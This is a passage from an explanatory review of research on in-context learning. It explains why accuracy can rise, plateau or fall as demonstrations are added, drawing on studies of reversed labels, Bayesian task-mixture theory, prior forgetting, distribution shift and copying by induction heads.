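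With abstract labels, small models did about equally well with 8 and 32 demonstrations, while large models improved steeply with more demonstrations. With only 16 demonstrations, OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 did as well with abstract labels as with the real ones. LLaMA-65B still did worse with abstract labels, but its accuracy was rising. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

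### How much the labels matter

These results limit the earlier claim that labels hardly matter. Min and colleagues mostly tested models of up to 13 billion parameters with 16 demonstrations, and Pan and colleagues also found little difference in accuracy between correct and random labels under similar conditions. The gap widened with larger models and longer prompts, because accuracy rose with correct labels but not with random ones.

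Random labels also leave the full set of possible answers in the prompt. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that when every demonstration had the same label, accuracy fell to 12% or less in models of 0.8 to 8 billion weights. A model can recognise a task from wrongly labelled demonstrations, but apparently only if the prompt contains the right set of labels.

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) describes a harsher test, in which the researchers reversed the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers against the true ones. A model that keeps using the rule it learned in pretraining should keep its accuracy, while one that learns the reversed rule should fall below 50%. With 16 demonstrations per class, reversing every label lowered the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models lost only a little.

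In the same study, instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but less likely to follow reversed ones. With all labels reversed, accuracy measured against the original labels fell as low as 31% for the base models but never went clearly below chance for the instruction-tuned ones. The tuning apparently strengthened the models' existing associations with words like "positive" more than it strengthened their ability to learn.

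### Why recognition levels off

A model that can only recognise tasks it already knows gains little from a longer prompt, because a few demonstrations can be enough to identify the task. If two tasks are equally likely at first and each demonstration gives 1 nat of evidence for the right one, the probability of the right task reaches 99.97% after eight demonstrations.

The remaining errors come from the pretrained rule, which a model limited to recognising known tasks can't improve by using more demonstrations. If the rule classifies 80% of film reviews correctly, accuracy stays near 80% with eight demonstrations or eight hundred. Accuracy would plateau in this way even if the prompt's format did no harm.

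Tasks with many labels are an exception, because later demonstrations can still introduce new labels. Labels such as "card not working" also make it fairly clear which messages belong under them, so the long rise in accuracy on the banking task may be partly due to recognition. Pan and colleagues' flat curves come from tasks with far fewer labels.

### Learning in smaller and newer models

Later work has weakened Pan and colleagues' conclusion that small models can't do task learning even with more demonstrations. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three base models with only 3 to 4 billion weights: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. All three learned to sort sentences under labels such as "foo" and "bar" from twelve or fewer demonstrations. This may be because the newer models were trained on far more text than OPT or GPT-3.

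They also found that as a model processes the prompt, some of its attention heads (the separate units that carry information between tokens) store the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, other heads find labels with a matching class and copy them into the answer. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class shifted Qwen's preference between the two answers by 2.87 nats, compared with 0.08 for a different sentence of the same class.

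This complicates the idea of task learning. To associate "pleasant" with "foo", the model must already be able to tell pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones. It has learned a new name for a familiar class, which is much easier than learning a new way to classify. Pan and colleagues anticipated this objection and conceded that learning arbitrary labels could be "an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

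In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) made recognition harder by disguising the inputs. They replaced some of the words throughout the prompt using a fixed code, so that "love" might always become "today". In a control version, they picked a replacement at random each time a word appeared, so there was no code to learn. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures task learning, because the words left in plain English help equally in both.

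For Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon reviews, this difference grew from 4.7 points with 5 demonstrations to 10.1 points with 50. On film reviews it grew from 2.6 to 6.5 points. It stayed small and showed no clear growth on sentence completion and on working out what a pronoun refers to. Fang and colleagues chose demonstrations that contained the disguised words from the test question, so the model would probably have learned less from randomly chosen ones.

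These results support the claim that models keep learning as demonstrations are added, but not the claim that this learning requires a very large model. The difference was about the same for Llama-3.1-70B as for the 8-billion-weight version. The larger model was more accurate on both versions of the prompt, which suggests that much of its advantage came from something other than learning from the demonstrations.

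Reversed labels also affect newer small models more than they affected the old ones. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews. Its accuracy fell from 90.4% with no demonstrations to 47.4% with eight reversed ones. The first reversed demonstration lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on the sentiment tasks, and most of the loss came with later ones.

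Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot override the meanings of labels, but the paper's measure of overriding counts only answers that match both the true label and its reversal, which is impossible. According to the accuracy figures, the model followed the reversed labels about half the time, so it had neither kept its old rule nor fully adopted the new one.

Task learning also occurs outside transformers. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) covers Mamba2-1.3B, which has no attention, and Zamba2-1.2B, which combines Mamba2 with attention. On some tasks, both models scored higher against the reversed labels when given demonstrations, and the gain grew with the number of demonstrations. Models that rely on attention still improved the most.

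### Competition during pretraining

A model could improve at recognition and learning together, or improve at one at the expense of the other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this trade-off in checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. They sampled 16 checkpoints from each model, plus the final one, and tested them all with random labels and with abstract labels.

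Two neighbouring checkpoints counted as showing competition if random-label accuracy and abstract-label accuracy moved in opposite directions between them, each by more than a percentage point. The intensity of the competition was the size of the fall divided by the size of the rise. If random-label accuracy fell by 2 points while abstract-label accuracy rose by 4, the intensity would be 0.5.

Every model showed some competition, and in some models it appeared in more than half of the intervals. Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at ordinary in-context learning, with a correlation of −0.591. Within the Pythia family, whose models share one training set-up, larger models mostly showed weaker competition.

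The evidence for a real conflict is weak. Two accuracies that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The analysis covered about eight models, and a correlation of −0.591 among so few could easily be due to chance. Accuracy with correct labels also tended to rise during the intervals that showed competition (in 78% of them for MiniCPM-2B and 57% for Amber-7B), which is hard to explain if competition is harmful.

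In fully trained models, the two abilities seem to depend on largely different parts of the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) scored every attention head in several Llama 3, Qwen and Yi models. Some heads mainly pushed the model towards the set of allowed answers, while others favoured the correct answer over the others in that set. The two groups overlapped little, and the researchers could disrupt one ability while largely sparing the other.

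### A model with groups of tasks

In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) derived both recognition and learning from a single ideal predictor. Their theory also shows how a few correct demonstrations can make its predictions worse.

They describe each task with two quantities. The first, μ, is the average input, and stands for what the inputs look like. The second, w, is the rule, which gives an answer of w times the input x, plus some noise. Tasks come in groups, much as film reviews and product reviews might form one group and translation exercises another. The pretraining tasks follow a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves with one for each group:

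$$P(\mu, w) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m\, \mathcal{N}(\mu;\, \mu_m, \sigma_\mu^2)\; \mathcal{N}(w;\, w_m, \sigma_w^2)$$

Here πₘ is group m's share of the pretraining tasks, μₘ is its typical input and wₘ is its typical rule. The standard deviations σ_μ and σ_w set how much tasks vary within a group. Individual inputs scatter around μ with standard deviation σₓ, and answers scatter around wx with standard deviation σ_y.

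After n demonstrations, the ideal predictor's beliefs are still a mixture of M bell curves, so Lin and Lee could write its prediction exactly. With a single input dimension, it is

$$\hat{y} = x \sum_{m=1}^{M} \tilde{\pi}_m \tilde{w}_m, \qquad \tilde{w}_m = \frac{w_m + \delta \sum_i x_i y_i}{1 + \delta \sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_y^2}$$

The demonstrations change this prediction in two ways. They shift each group's rule from wₘ to w̃ₘ, which moves towards the rule that fits the pairs best. They also re-weight the groups, and the new weights simplify to

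$$\tilde{\pi}_m \propto \pi_m \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\bar{x} - \mu_m)^2}{2\left(\sigma_\mu^2 + \frac{\sigma_x^2}{n+1}\right)}\right) \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat{w} - w_m)^2}{2\left(\sigma_w^2 + \frac{\sigma_y^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}\right)}\right)$$

The first exponential compares x̄, the average of all the inputs including the new one, with the group's typical input. The second compares ŵ, the rule that best fits the demonstrations, with the group's typical rule. A group therefore gains weight if its typical input is close to x̄, even when its rule is wrong.

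Re-weighting corresponds to task recognition, and shifting corresponds to task learning. If tasks within a group are very similar, δ is small and the rules shift slowly. The first few demonstrations then mostly change the weights, and task learning becomes the main effect only after many more.

### Retrieving the wrong group

Lin and Lee's simplest example has two equally common groups. Group A has inputs around +1 and rules near w = −1, while group B has inputs around −1 and rules near w = +1. The prompt combines inputs around +1, as in group A, with the rule w = +1, as in group B. The standard deviations are 0.05 for μ and w, 1 for the inputs and 2 for the answers.

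On average, each demonstration's input provides 2 nats of evidence for group A, and its answer provides 1 nat for group B. The average net effect is therefore 1 nat per demonstration in favour of group A, which has the wrong rule. The table gives the formulas' results for a new input of 1, whose correct answer is also 1, assuming every demonstration provides the average amount of evidence.

| Demonstrations | Weight on group A | Group A's rule after shifting | Prediction | Squared error |
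|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | −1.00 | −0.76 | 3.10 |
| 1 | 95% | −1.00 | −0.90 | 3.61 |
| 4 | 99.7% | −0.99 | −0.98 | 3.94 |
| 32 | about 100% | −0.92 | −0.92 | 3.70 |
| 100 | about 100% | −0.78 | −0.78 | 3.16 |
| 800 | about 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8,000 | about 100% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

The prediction is poor even without demonstrations, because the new input itself looks like group A. The first four demonstrations make the predictor almost certain of the wrong group, and its error rises, which corresponds to an early dip in accuracy. The error returns to its zero-shot level at about 110 demonstrations and then keeps falling.

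The recovery happens because group A's rule gradually moves from −1 towards +1. Group A keeps almost all the weight throughout, so the recovery doesn't come from switching groups. In the earlier example with two concepts, the concepts could not change, so evidence for the wrong one did lasting damage.

Whether accuracy dips depends on how much the rules vary within a group. If σ_w is 0.5 instead of 0.05, the same calculation gives an error of 2.89 after one demonstration, which is already below the zero-shot error. Lin and Lee prove that a dip must occur if relying entirely on the misleading group's rule is worse than the zero-shot prediction and the tasks within each group are similar enough.

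They illustrate wrong retrieval with a prompt that gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of an apple and its Korean translation, followed by an English question about the colour of a banana. The model should have translated the second question but instead answered it in Korean. The input looked like a question to answer, and one demonstration wasn't enough to establish that the task was translation. We can't tell from a single prompt how often this happens.

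The theory also assumes an ideal predictor. Lin and Lee trained small transformers on sequences from their mixture, and these came close to the ideal, though less so with more groups or input dimensions. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, studied a similar problem in which the prompt includes a description of the task that may be wrong. Transformers trained on such prompts also came close to the ideal. Pretrained language models that answered directly made too little use of very specific descriptions, and most matched the ideal predictor closely only when they could reason first. The theory may therefore fit current models better when they reason before answering.

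### When learning makes accuracy worse

Lin and Lee's theory also predicts that a few randomly labelled demonstrations should help, because their inputs still identify the right group, but that many should hurt, because the predictor starts to learn from labels unrelated to the inputs.

The two-group example shows this if the pretrained rules match the inputs, with w = +1 for inputs around +1 and w = −1 for inputs around −1. Suppose the demonstrations have inputs around +1 and random answers that average zero, and the predictor should use w = +1. For a new input of 1, its estimate of w rises from 0.76 with no demonstrations to 0.995 with four. The estimate then falls to 0.96 with 32 demonstrations and 0.50 with 800. With still more, it approaches zero, where the input no longer affects the answer.

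Pan and colleagues' random-label curves stayed flat, but they only went up to 32 demonstrations. Lin and Lee repeated Min and colleagues' experiment on five classification datasets with models that could take longer prompts: Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, two sizes of Llama 2, and GPT-4. With random labels, errors eventually began to rise, after far fewer demonstrations than with correct labels. The two kinds of prompt differed only in their labels, so prompt length and format can't explain the difference.

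They also gave GPT-4 an arithmetic task in which each demonstration put "(?)" between two two-digit numbers and gave their sum plus one as the answer, as in 73(?)80=154. The table shows what share of GPT-4's answers followed each rule.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary sum | Sum plus one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% | 29.8% |
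| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |

With no demonstrations, GPT-4 often replied with a question about what the operation was. After one or two, it treated the task as ordinary addition, even though every answer shown was off by one. By the eighth, it had mostly learned the actual rule. As predicted, the model recognised a known task before it learned the new one.

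Accuracy in these figures peaks at two demonstrations and then collapses if ordinary sums count as correct, but it rises throughout if answers that follow the prompt's rule count instead. A late decline can therefore mean that the model is learning well from demonstrations that don't quite represent the test, as with the edited film reviews that Qiu and colleagues used. Lin and Lee's theory doesn't explain a late decline when the demonstrations and the test share one rule, because their predictor's error eventually falls towards zero in that case.

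Correct demonstrations can also lower accuracy by leading a model to stop using a reliable shortcut. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, asked models how many legs were visible in pictures of animals. Some of the pictures had been altered, such as one of a peacock with three legs. Without demonstrations, models often gave the usual number for the species. The demonstrations included both ordinary and altered pictures, all with correct answers.

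With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy rose by 29.4 points on altered pictures but fell by 6.3 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 32.6 points and lost 7.0. The demonstrations seem to have moved the models from recalling a fact to counting, which they did less reliably. On the other four tasks, such as naming colours and shapes, both models' accuracy on ordinary pictures fell little or not at all. A test of only ordinary animals would have shown demonstrations lowering accuracy, even though the models had picked up the task that the prompt set.

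### Whether the early dip needs a format mismatch

Lin and Lee's predictor is pretrained only on lists of input-answer pairs in the same format as the prompt, but its error can still rise with the first few demonstrations. An early drop in accuracy is therefore not, on its own, evidence that an unfamiliar format is the cause.

The example has another kind of mismatch, because no pretraining group pairs inputs around +1 with the rule w = +1. An ideal predictor's average error can rise only if the prompts differ from its pretraining data, and Lin and Lee show that an unusual pairing of inputs and rule is enough to raise it.

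Wrong retrieval and format mismatch are also compatible explanations. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the joins between demonstrations can be evidence for the wrong concept, so an unfamiliar format can cause wrong retrieval, as can misleading inputs. An unfamiliar format fits the early dip in their synthetic language better than misleading inputs do, because the tasks in those prompts came from pretraining. Lin and Lee cite GPT-3's dip on LAMBADA as an example of the effect, but nobody has identified a wrong task that one demonstration would cause the model to retrieve.

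Gao and Gao's work suggests why the first few demonstrations might be especially risky in real models. The lookup they found stays mostly off until some label has appeared at least twice. So a prompt with one positive and one negative review would give the model hints about the task but little chance to learn from the review-label pairs. They showed this for arbitrary labels, though, and did not connect it to early drops in accuracy.

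If misleading inputs cause the dip, the wrong answers should belong to some other recognisable task, as in the banana example, and the dip should shrink when the inputs no longer suggest that task. If the format causes it, the dip should depend on the layout and appear even when the inputs suggest the right task. Falcon-7B's dip on news topics fits neither explanation well, since correcting the model's bias towards certain answers removed most of it. Further training on lists of demonstrations would distinguish the two causes more clearly, because it should remove a dip caused by the format but not one caused by misleading inputs.

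## Following the demonstrations too closely

When GPT-4 learned from its demonstrations to add one to every sum, it followed them correctly, and its answers were wrong only by the standard of ordinary addition. A model can make the same kind of error whenever the question differs from the demonstrations. This is the closest in-context learning comes to ordinary overfitting, because the model fits the examples in its prompt and does worse on a new one.

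### Losing the prior during training

*Prior Forgetting and In-Context Overfitting* (Lee, 2025) studies this failure in a toy transformer simple enough to analyse exactly. Each task is a vector w, and the answer to an input x is the dot product of w and x. A prompt gives several inputs with their answers, then a new input. The task vectors scatter around a common centre μ, so a model could make a reasonable guess from μ without using the demonstrations.

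The transformer uses linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the usual softmax normalisation. In the reduced version that Lee analyses, training adjusts only two numbers, α and κ, and the model answers as if the task were

$$\hat{w} \propto \alpha\mu + \kappa w$$

Here w is the task in the demonstrations. The number α sets how much the model relies on the prior that all tasks share (task recognition), and κ sets how much it relies on the demonstrations (task learning).

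In training, the demonstrations and the question always come from the same task. For the test, Lee draws two tasks from the same cluster and uses one for the demonstrations and the other for the question. The two tasks have only μ in common. With many demonstrations and independent inputs of unit variance, the average squared errors work out as

$$\text{same task} = (1-\alpha-\kappa)^2\|\mu\|^2 + (1-\kappa)^2 s$$

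$$\text{different tasks} = (1-\alpha-\kappa)^2\|\mu\|^2 + (1+\kappa^2)\, s$$

where s is the average squared distance between a task and the centre.

Training minimises the first error. Early on, raising either α or κ brings the model closer to μ, so both grow. Only κ can reduce the second term, so κ keeps growing after the model has got μ right. The sum of α and κ then exceeds 1, the model overshoots μ, and training corrects this by shrinking α. By the end of training, κ is 1 and α is 0, because the demonstrations reveal the whole task, including the part that μ used to supply.

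This table applies the formulas with ‖μ‖² = 1 and s = 0.25, starting both numbers at zero. The time units are arbitrary.

| Training time | α (prior) | κ (demonstrations) | Error, same task | Error, different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The error on training prompts falls throughout, while the error on mismatched prompts falls and then rises. The rise comes from the κ²s term, which is the error added by applying the peculiarities of one task to a question from another. A model that ignored the demonstrations and used μ alone would have an error of only 0.25 on the mismatched prompts.

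Lee calls the loss of α "prior forgetting" and the growing reliance on the prompt "in-context overfitting", and found the same U in a more realistic transformer. Panwar and colleagues (2023) had reported a similar effect in *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning*, where a transformer first generalised to a full range of tasks and later lost that ability while fitting its pretraining data. *In-Context Benign Overfitting* has a similar name but describes a different effect, in which larger models memorise their pretraining tasks more faithfully and also do better on new ones.

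Lee's U-shaped curve is over training steps, not the number of demonstrations. α and κ are fixed once training stops, so adding demonstrations doesn't change the balance between them. The result can't explain why accuracy would peak at 25 demonstrations and then fall. It could help explain why two models respond differently to the same prompt, since one may have kept more of its prior than the other.

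This failure can also happen without a format mismatch. The toy transformer trains only on lists of input-answer pairs, and it fails because the demonstrations don't match the question. Real pretraining text is less likely to drive α to zero, because the earlier part of a web page rarely reveals everything about what comes next. A language model that dropped its prior knowledge would predict most documents badly.

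### Demonstrations from a different source

Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar (2025), in *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification*, varied the number of demonstrations and looked at three kinds of difference between the demonstrations and the test questions. In a domain shift, the texts come from different subject areas, as when the demonstrations show sentiment in film reviews and the test questions are about kitchen appliances. In an adversarial shift, the test questions are designed to fool a model. In a dialect shift, the demonstrations and questions use different varieties of a language.

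All of these lowered accuracy compared with demonstrations from the same source as the questions, and accuracy fell further as the number of demonstrations grew. Hatanpää and colleagues call the relationship "inversely proportional". They almost certainly don't mean this literally, since accuracy would then halve each time the number of demonstrations doubled. But a decline is what one would expect if each added demonstration pulls the model towards the wrong kind of text.

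They then removed the demonstrations and described the target texts in words instead. Across six families of open models, this raised accuracy to the level that demonstrations from the right source had given. The models evidently could classify the shifted texts, and the unsuitable demonstrations had interfered. This doesn't rule out harm from the list format, however, because a zero-shot prompt removes the list as well as its unsuitable contents. A cleaner comparison would keep the list and change only where its examples come from.

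*Provable Adversarial Robustness in In-Context Learning* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It analyses transformers with linear attention and finds that an adversarial shift increases the number of examples a model needs by an amount proportional to the square of the shift's size, which implies that the remedy for a shift is more demonstrations. The two results may be compatible, since extra examples should help if they carry information about the shifted task, and Hatanpää and colleagues added examples from the unshifted one.

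### Artificial tasks with shifted inputs

The largest study of shifted inputs, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), found that accuracy mostly rises with more demonstrations. It gave four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE) between 0 and 100 demonstrations of nine artificial tasks. One task is to decide whether a string of digits contains an even number of zeros, and another is to decide whether a path through a network visits every point exactly once. The inputs contain as little natural language as possible, so that models can't rely on what they know about words.

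Small random processes generated the inputs. De Wynter changed the probabilities in these processes to make test inputs look progressively less like the demonstrations, while the rule for the answer stayed the same. The models answered 1,000 questions at each of five levels of shift, from none to 0.85 on a scale of differences in probability.

Averaged over the four models, accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 demonstrations on seven of the nine tasks. On a task about completing a path through a maze, accuracy rose from 9% with two demonstrations and no instructions to 77% with 100. Part of that rise came from better formatting. Any reply in the wrong format counted as an error, and de Wynter attributes the poor results with two demonstrations partly to such replies.

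Shifting the inputs lowered accuracy under all five main prompt styles. The fitted slope was −0.4 for prompts with demonstrations alone and −1.4 for chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out steps before answering. Chain of thought was also the best style on four of the tasks. De Wynter concludes that the more effective prompts make the model depend more on the inputs it has seen, which would be a form of overfitting.

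Two details weaken that conclusion. When de Wynter separated badly formatted replies from wrong answers, the special sensitivity of chain of thought became hard to see, so formatting may account for some of it. GPT-4o also lost less accuracy to the shift when the labels were random. De Wynter takes this as a sign that models given correct labels focus on spurious features, but a model given random labels has little accuracy to lose.

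The slopes for shift are averages over prompts of different lengths, so they can't show whether the loss grows as demonstrations are added. It might, because de Wynter reports that in follow-up tests on GPT-4o with altered sets of demonstrations, chain-of-thought accuracy fell with more demonstrations in every version. But the paper's discussion says that chain of thought declined consistently as shift increased, so one of the two statements may be a slip.

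Unsuitable demonstrations hurt in one study while demonstrations kept helping in the other, probably because the models knew more about one task beforehand. They can judge sentiment without any examples, so demonstrations from the wrong source can displace an ability they already have. Prior knowledge hardly helps with a string of arbitrary symbols, so even a skewed set of examples is better than none. In terms of Lee's model, following the prompt does little harm when the prior isn't very useful.

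### Continuing a pattern in the answers

Even demonstrations from the right task can also mislead a model if their answers form a pattern. Many transformers contain induction heads, which help them continue patterns. These attention heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it, so after "A B … A" they make B more likely.

Pretraining rewards this behaviour. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) analysed English Wikipedia, about 5.7 billion tokens, in stretches of 1,024 tokens, and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a stretch, the more likely it was to come next. A model that raises the probability of repeated words will therefore predict its training text better. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) similarly measures, for pairs of words,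 how often the first word recurs in the text and how often the same word follows it the second time.

In a classification prompt, these habits can become a preference for certain labels. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists majority-label bias, a preference for the label that occurs most often in the demonstrations, and recency bias, a preference for the labels nearest the end. The film prompt from the beginning has two "negative" labels out of three and ends with a "negative", so it would trigger both.

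More demonstrations don't reliably remove a preference for one label. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) compares ordinary models with diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing strictly from left to right. The models labelled texts "safe" or "unsafe", and the demonstrations alternated between the two labels. As the number of demonstrations grew, Qwen3.5 and a diffusion model called iLLaDA stayed strongly biased, Llama-3 slowly recovered, and LLaDA-Base, another diffusion model, became biased in the other direction. The demonstrations had created iLLaDA's bias, since it leaned towards "safe" without them and towards "unsafe" once it had some.

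Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, built prompts in which following the demonstrations' pattern gives a different answer from solving the task. In one set, every demonstration has the same answer. For example, the model sees several small equations whose solution is always 83, then one whose solution is 16. In another set, the answers count upwards. For example, the first three answers are 1, 2 and 3, and the model then has to work out 68 − 60.

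The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the count will output 4. Every demonstration here is correct. The full version of this test has 32 demonstrations, so continuing the count gives 33.

Wen and colleagues ran such tests on OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The 32-billion-weight version's accuracy on the counting prompt went from 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training to 0% after 2.19 trillion, then back to 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets was stable over the same training run, so the drop wasn't a general failure. The 7-billion-weight version copied much more consistently, and its accuracy on a letter-counting task with four demonstrations stayed near 0% throughout.

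The researchers checked whether these jumps were noise from training. One more training step hardly changed a checkpoint's behaviour, even with a large step size, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints only made the jumps smaller. They think that circuits for copying and circuits for solving the task compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which prevail. The same models also swung between following reversed sentiment labels and ignoring them, so they sometimes didn't follow their demonstrations closely enough.

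To test the role of the data, Wen and colleagues continued training one 32-billion-weight checkpoint on selected parts of the pretraining text. They chose some parts because the original run had moved towards copying on them, and others because it had moved towards solving the problems. Training on either selection kept the model to the corresponding behaviour, whereas with randomly chosen text it kept switching between the two. The researchers call this experiment preliminary. They chose the text by its effect on the model, so it remains unclear what about the text encourages copying.

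Each dataset in this study used a fixed number of demonstrations, so the results don't show how copying changes as a prompt gets longer. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* suggests that copying should increase, because each repetition raises the probability of another. If so, a model would be more likely to copy after 32 answers in sequence than after three.

### One wrong demonstration among eight

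A model can copy a demonstration even when most of the prompt contradicts it. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) showed models a few equations in which a question mark stood for an unknown operation, such as 8 ? 6 = 14 and 3 ? 5 = 8. The models had to work out the operation and apply it to a new pair of numbers. The researchers changed the answer in one demonstration so that it followed a different operation, as in 7 ? 2 = 5. A second task used invented words for colours and objects, with one wrong translation among the right ones.

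In a test of four models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, a single wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Accuracy still dropped when there were eight demonstrations and seven of them fit the right rule. The size of the drop also depended on the wrong demonstration's position in the list, although every position carried the same amount of evidence.

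When the change turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, the new answer followed the corrupted operation in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Only three operations were possible, so a model that picked one of the two wrong ones at random would have matched the corrupted one about half the time. Both rates are higher, which is good evidence that the models were following the corrupted demonstration, though the comparison with chance makes 71% less striking.

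Jiao and colleagues found traces of both operations in the models' middle layers, and the models settled on an answer only near the final layer. Some attention heads concentrated on particular positions in the list of demonstrations, and their output changed sharply when the demonstration there was wrong. Other heads, mostly in late layers, moved support from the right operation to the wrong one. Switching off five to ten of these heads improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms for Llama-3.2-3B, but by less than 2% for Qwen3-4B, so these heads are at most part of the cause.

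Accuracy also dipped when none of the demonstrations were corrupted. Llama-3.2-3B identified the operation and got the right answer 83% of the time with four demonstrations, 69% with six and 75% with eight. With the same numbers of demonstrations, Qwen3-0.6B scored 95%, 88% and 91% on the invented words. The operation task had only 60 questions and Llama's results varied by as much as 8 points between runs, so the dip could be partly noise. If the dip is real, copying a wrong rule can't be the reason, because none of these demonstrations contained one.

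In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) swapped the labels on 14 classification datasets so that each class consistently had the wrong one, and used up to 40 demonstrations. GPT-J was less accurate with swapped labels than with correct ones, and the gap tended to widen as demonstrations were added, reaching 28 points. On tasks with more than two labels, the model ended up choosing the swapped label about twice as often as it had at the start.

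GPT-J still seemed to reach the right answer partway through its computation. When Halawi and colleagues took its prediction after layer 16 instead of the final layer, accuracy with swapped labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. They traced part of the effect to "false induction heads", late attention heads that find similar earlier inputs and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by an average of 38.9%.

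When labels are swapped consistently, a model that adopts the swap has learned the rule in the prompt, and its answers are wrong only because they are scored against the original labels. Copying the error is less justified when only one of eight sums is wrong, since the best response is to treat that sum as a mistake. Very small models may copy text even when it isn't presented as a good example. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested models of up to 0.6 billion weights and found that after a call to a software tool returned an error, they became more likely to repeat the call. For the smallest model, about nine-tenths of the effect came from the call's presence in the text, and marking it as a failure made repetition slightly more likely still.

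### Is copying a rival explanation?

Whether copying and format mismatch are competing explanations depends on what the mismatch does. If an unfamiliar format only makes a model's predictions unreliable, the two compete, and copying has better evidence. Unreliable predictions should produce scattered errors, but the models in these experiments made specific errors that were predictable from the prompt, such as answering 33 or subtracting when seven demonstrations out of eight had added.

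Copying fits much better with the version in Xie and colleagues' theory, in which the prompt is evidence for the wrong kind of document. In most text, a column that runs 1, 2, 3 continues with 4, and a word that has appeared ten times is likely to appear again. A model that answers this way is making a good prediction about ordinary text, but the user meant the list as a set of separate problems. So copying is best seen as one way a model falls back on patterns that helped it predict its pretraining text. However, the misleading evidence is in the answers, not in the layout or the jumps between unrelated inputs. None of these studies kept the answers fixed while making the format more natural, so they don't directly support the claim that an unfamiliar format causes the copying.

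Unlike a one-time format penalty, the harm from copying can grow with each demonstration. Longer prompts may also encourage copying. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) found that all seven models it tested copied more of the prompt into their reasoning as the prompt grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. But copying lowers accuracy only if it favours wrong answers. If the labels are balanced and in mixed order, repetition strengthens all of them about equally. Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of demonstrations from each class, so majority-label bias can't explain GPT-4's decline on CB, although recency bias might have contributed.

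The OLMo 3 checkpoints are hard to explain solely by a mismatch between the prompt and the pretraining distribution. The developers shuffled the pretraining data, so the model learned from the same mix of text throughout, and the test prompts kept the same format. The mismatch therefore barely changed, yet the model went from solving the problems to copying the pattern and back, scoring 81%, then 0%, then 81.7%.

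## Experiments that change the training data

If accuracy falls because the prompt format is unfamiliar, a model trained on text more like the prompt should lose accuracy only after more demonstrations, or not at all. A test would train two models on datasets that differ only in how closely they resemble the prompt, then measure each model's accuracy as demonstrations are added. The closest experiments use toy transformers or also change something besides the format, such as the length of the training sequences.

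### Chains built from fragments

In one toy experiment, accuracy peaks at a single demonstration when the test prompts differ from the training sequences, and doesn't decline when the difference is small. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, wanted to know whether a model could join up facts that never appear together in its training data. They fix a set of hidden rules that link letters in a chain, for example that B is always 3 more than A, and C is always 9 more than B. The model never sees the whole chain in training. It sees fragments such as A and B, mixed with irrelevant letters that have random values. Leaving out some meaningless filler words, a training sequence looks like this:

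```
H=?: A=110, Z=1, B=113, H=5
H=?: A=102, Z=4, B=105, H=9
H=?: A=120,
```

The test prompts contain the whole chain and no irrelevant letters:

```
C=?: A=134, B=137, C=146
C=?: A=103, B=106, C=115
C=?: A=124,
```

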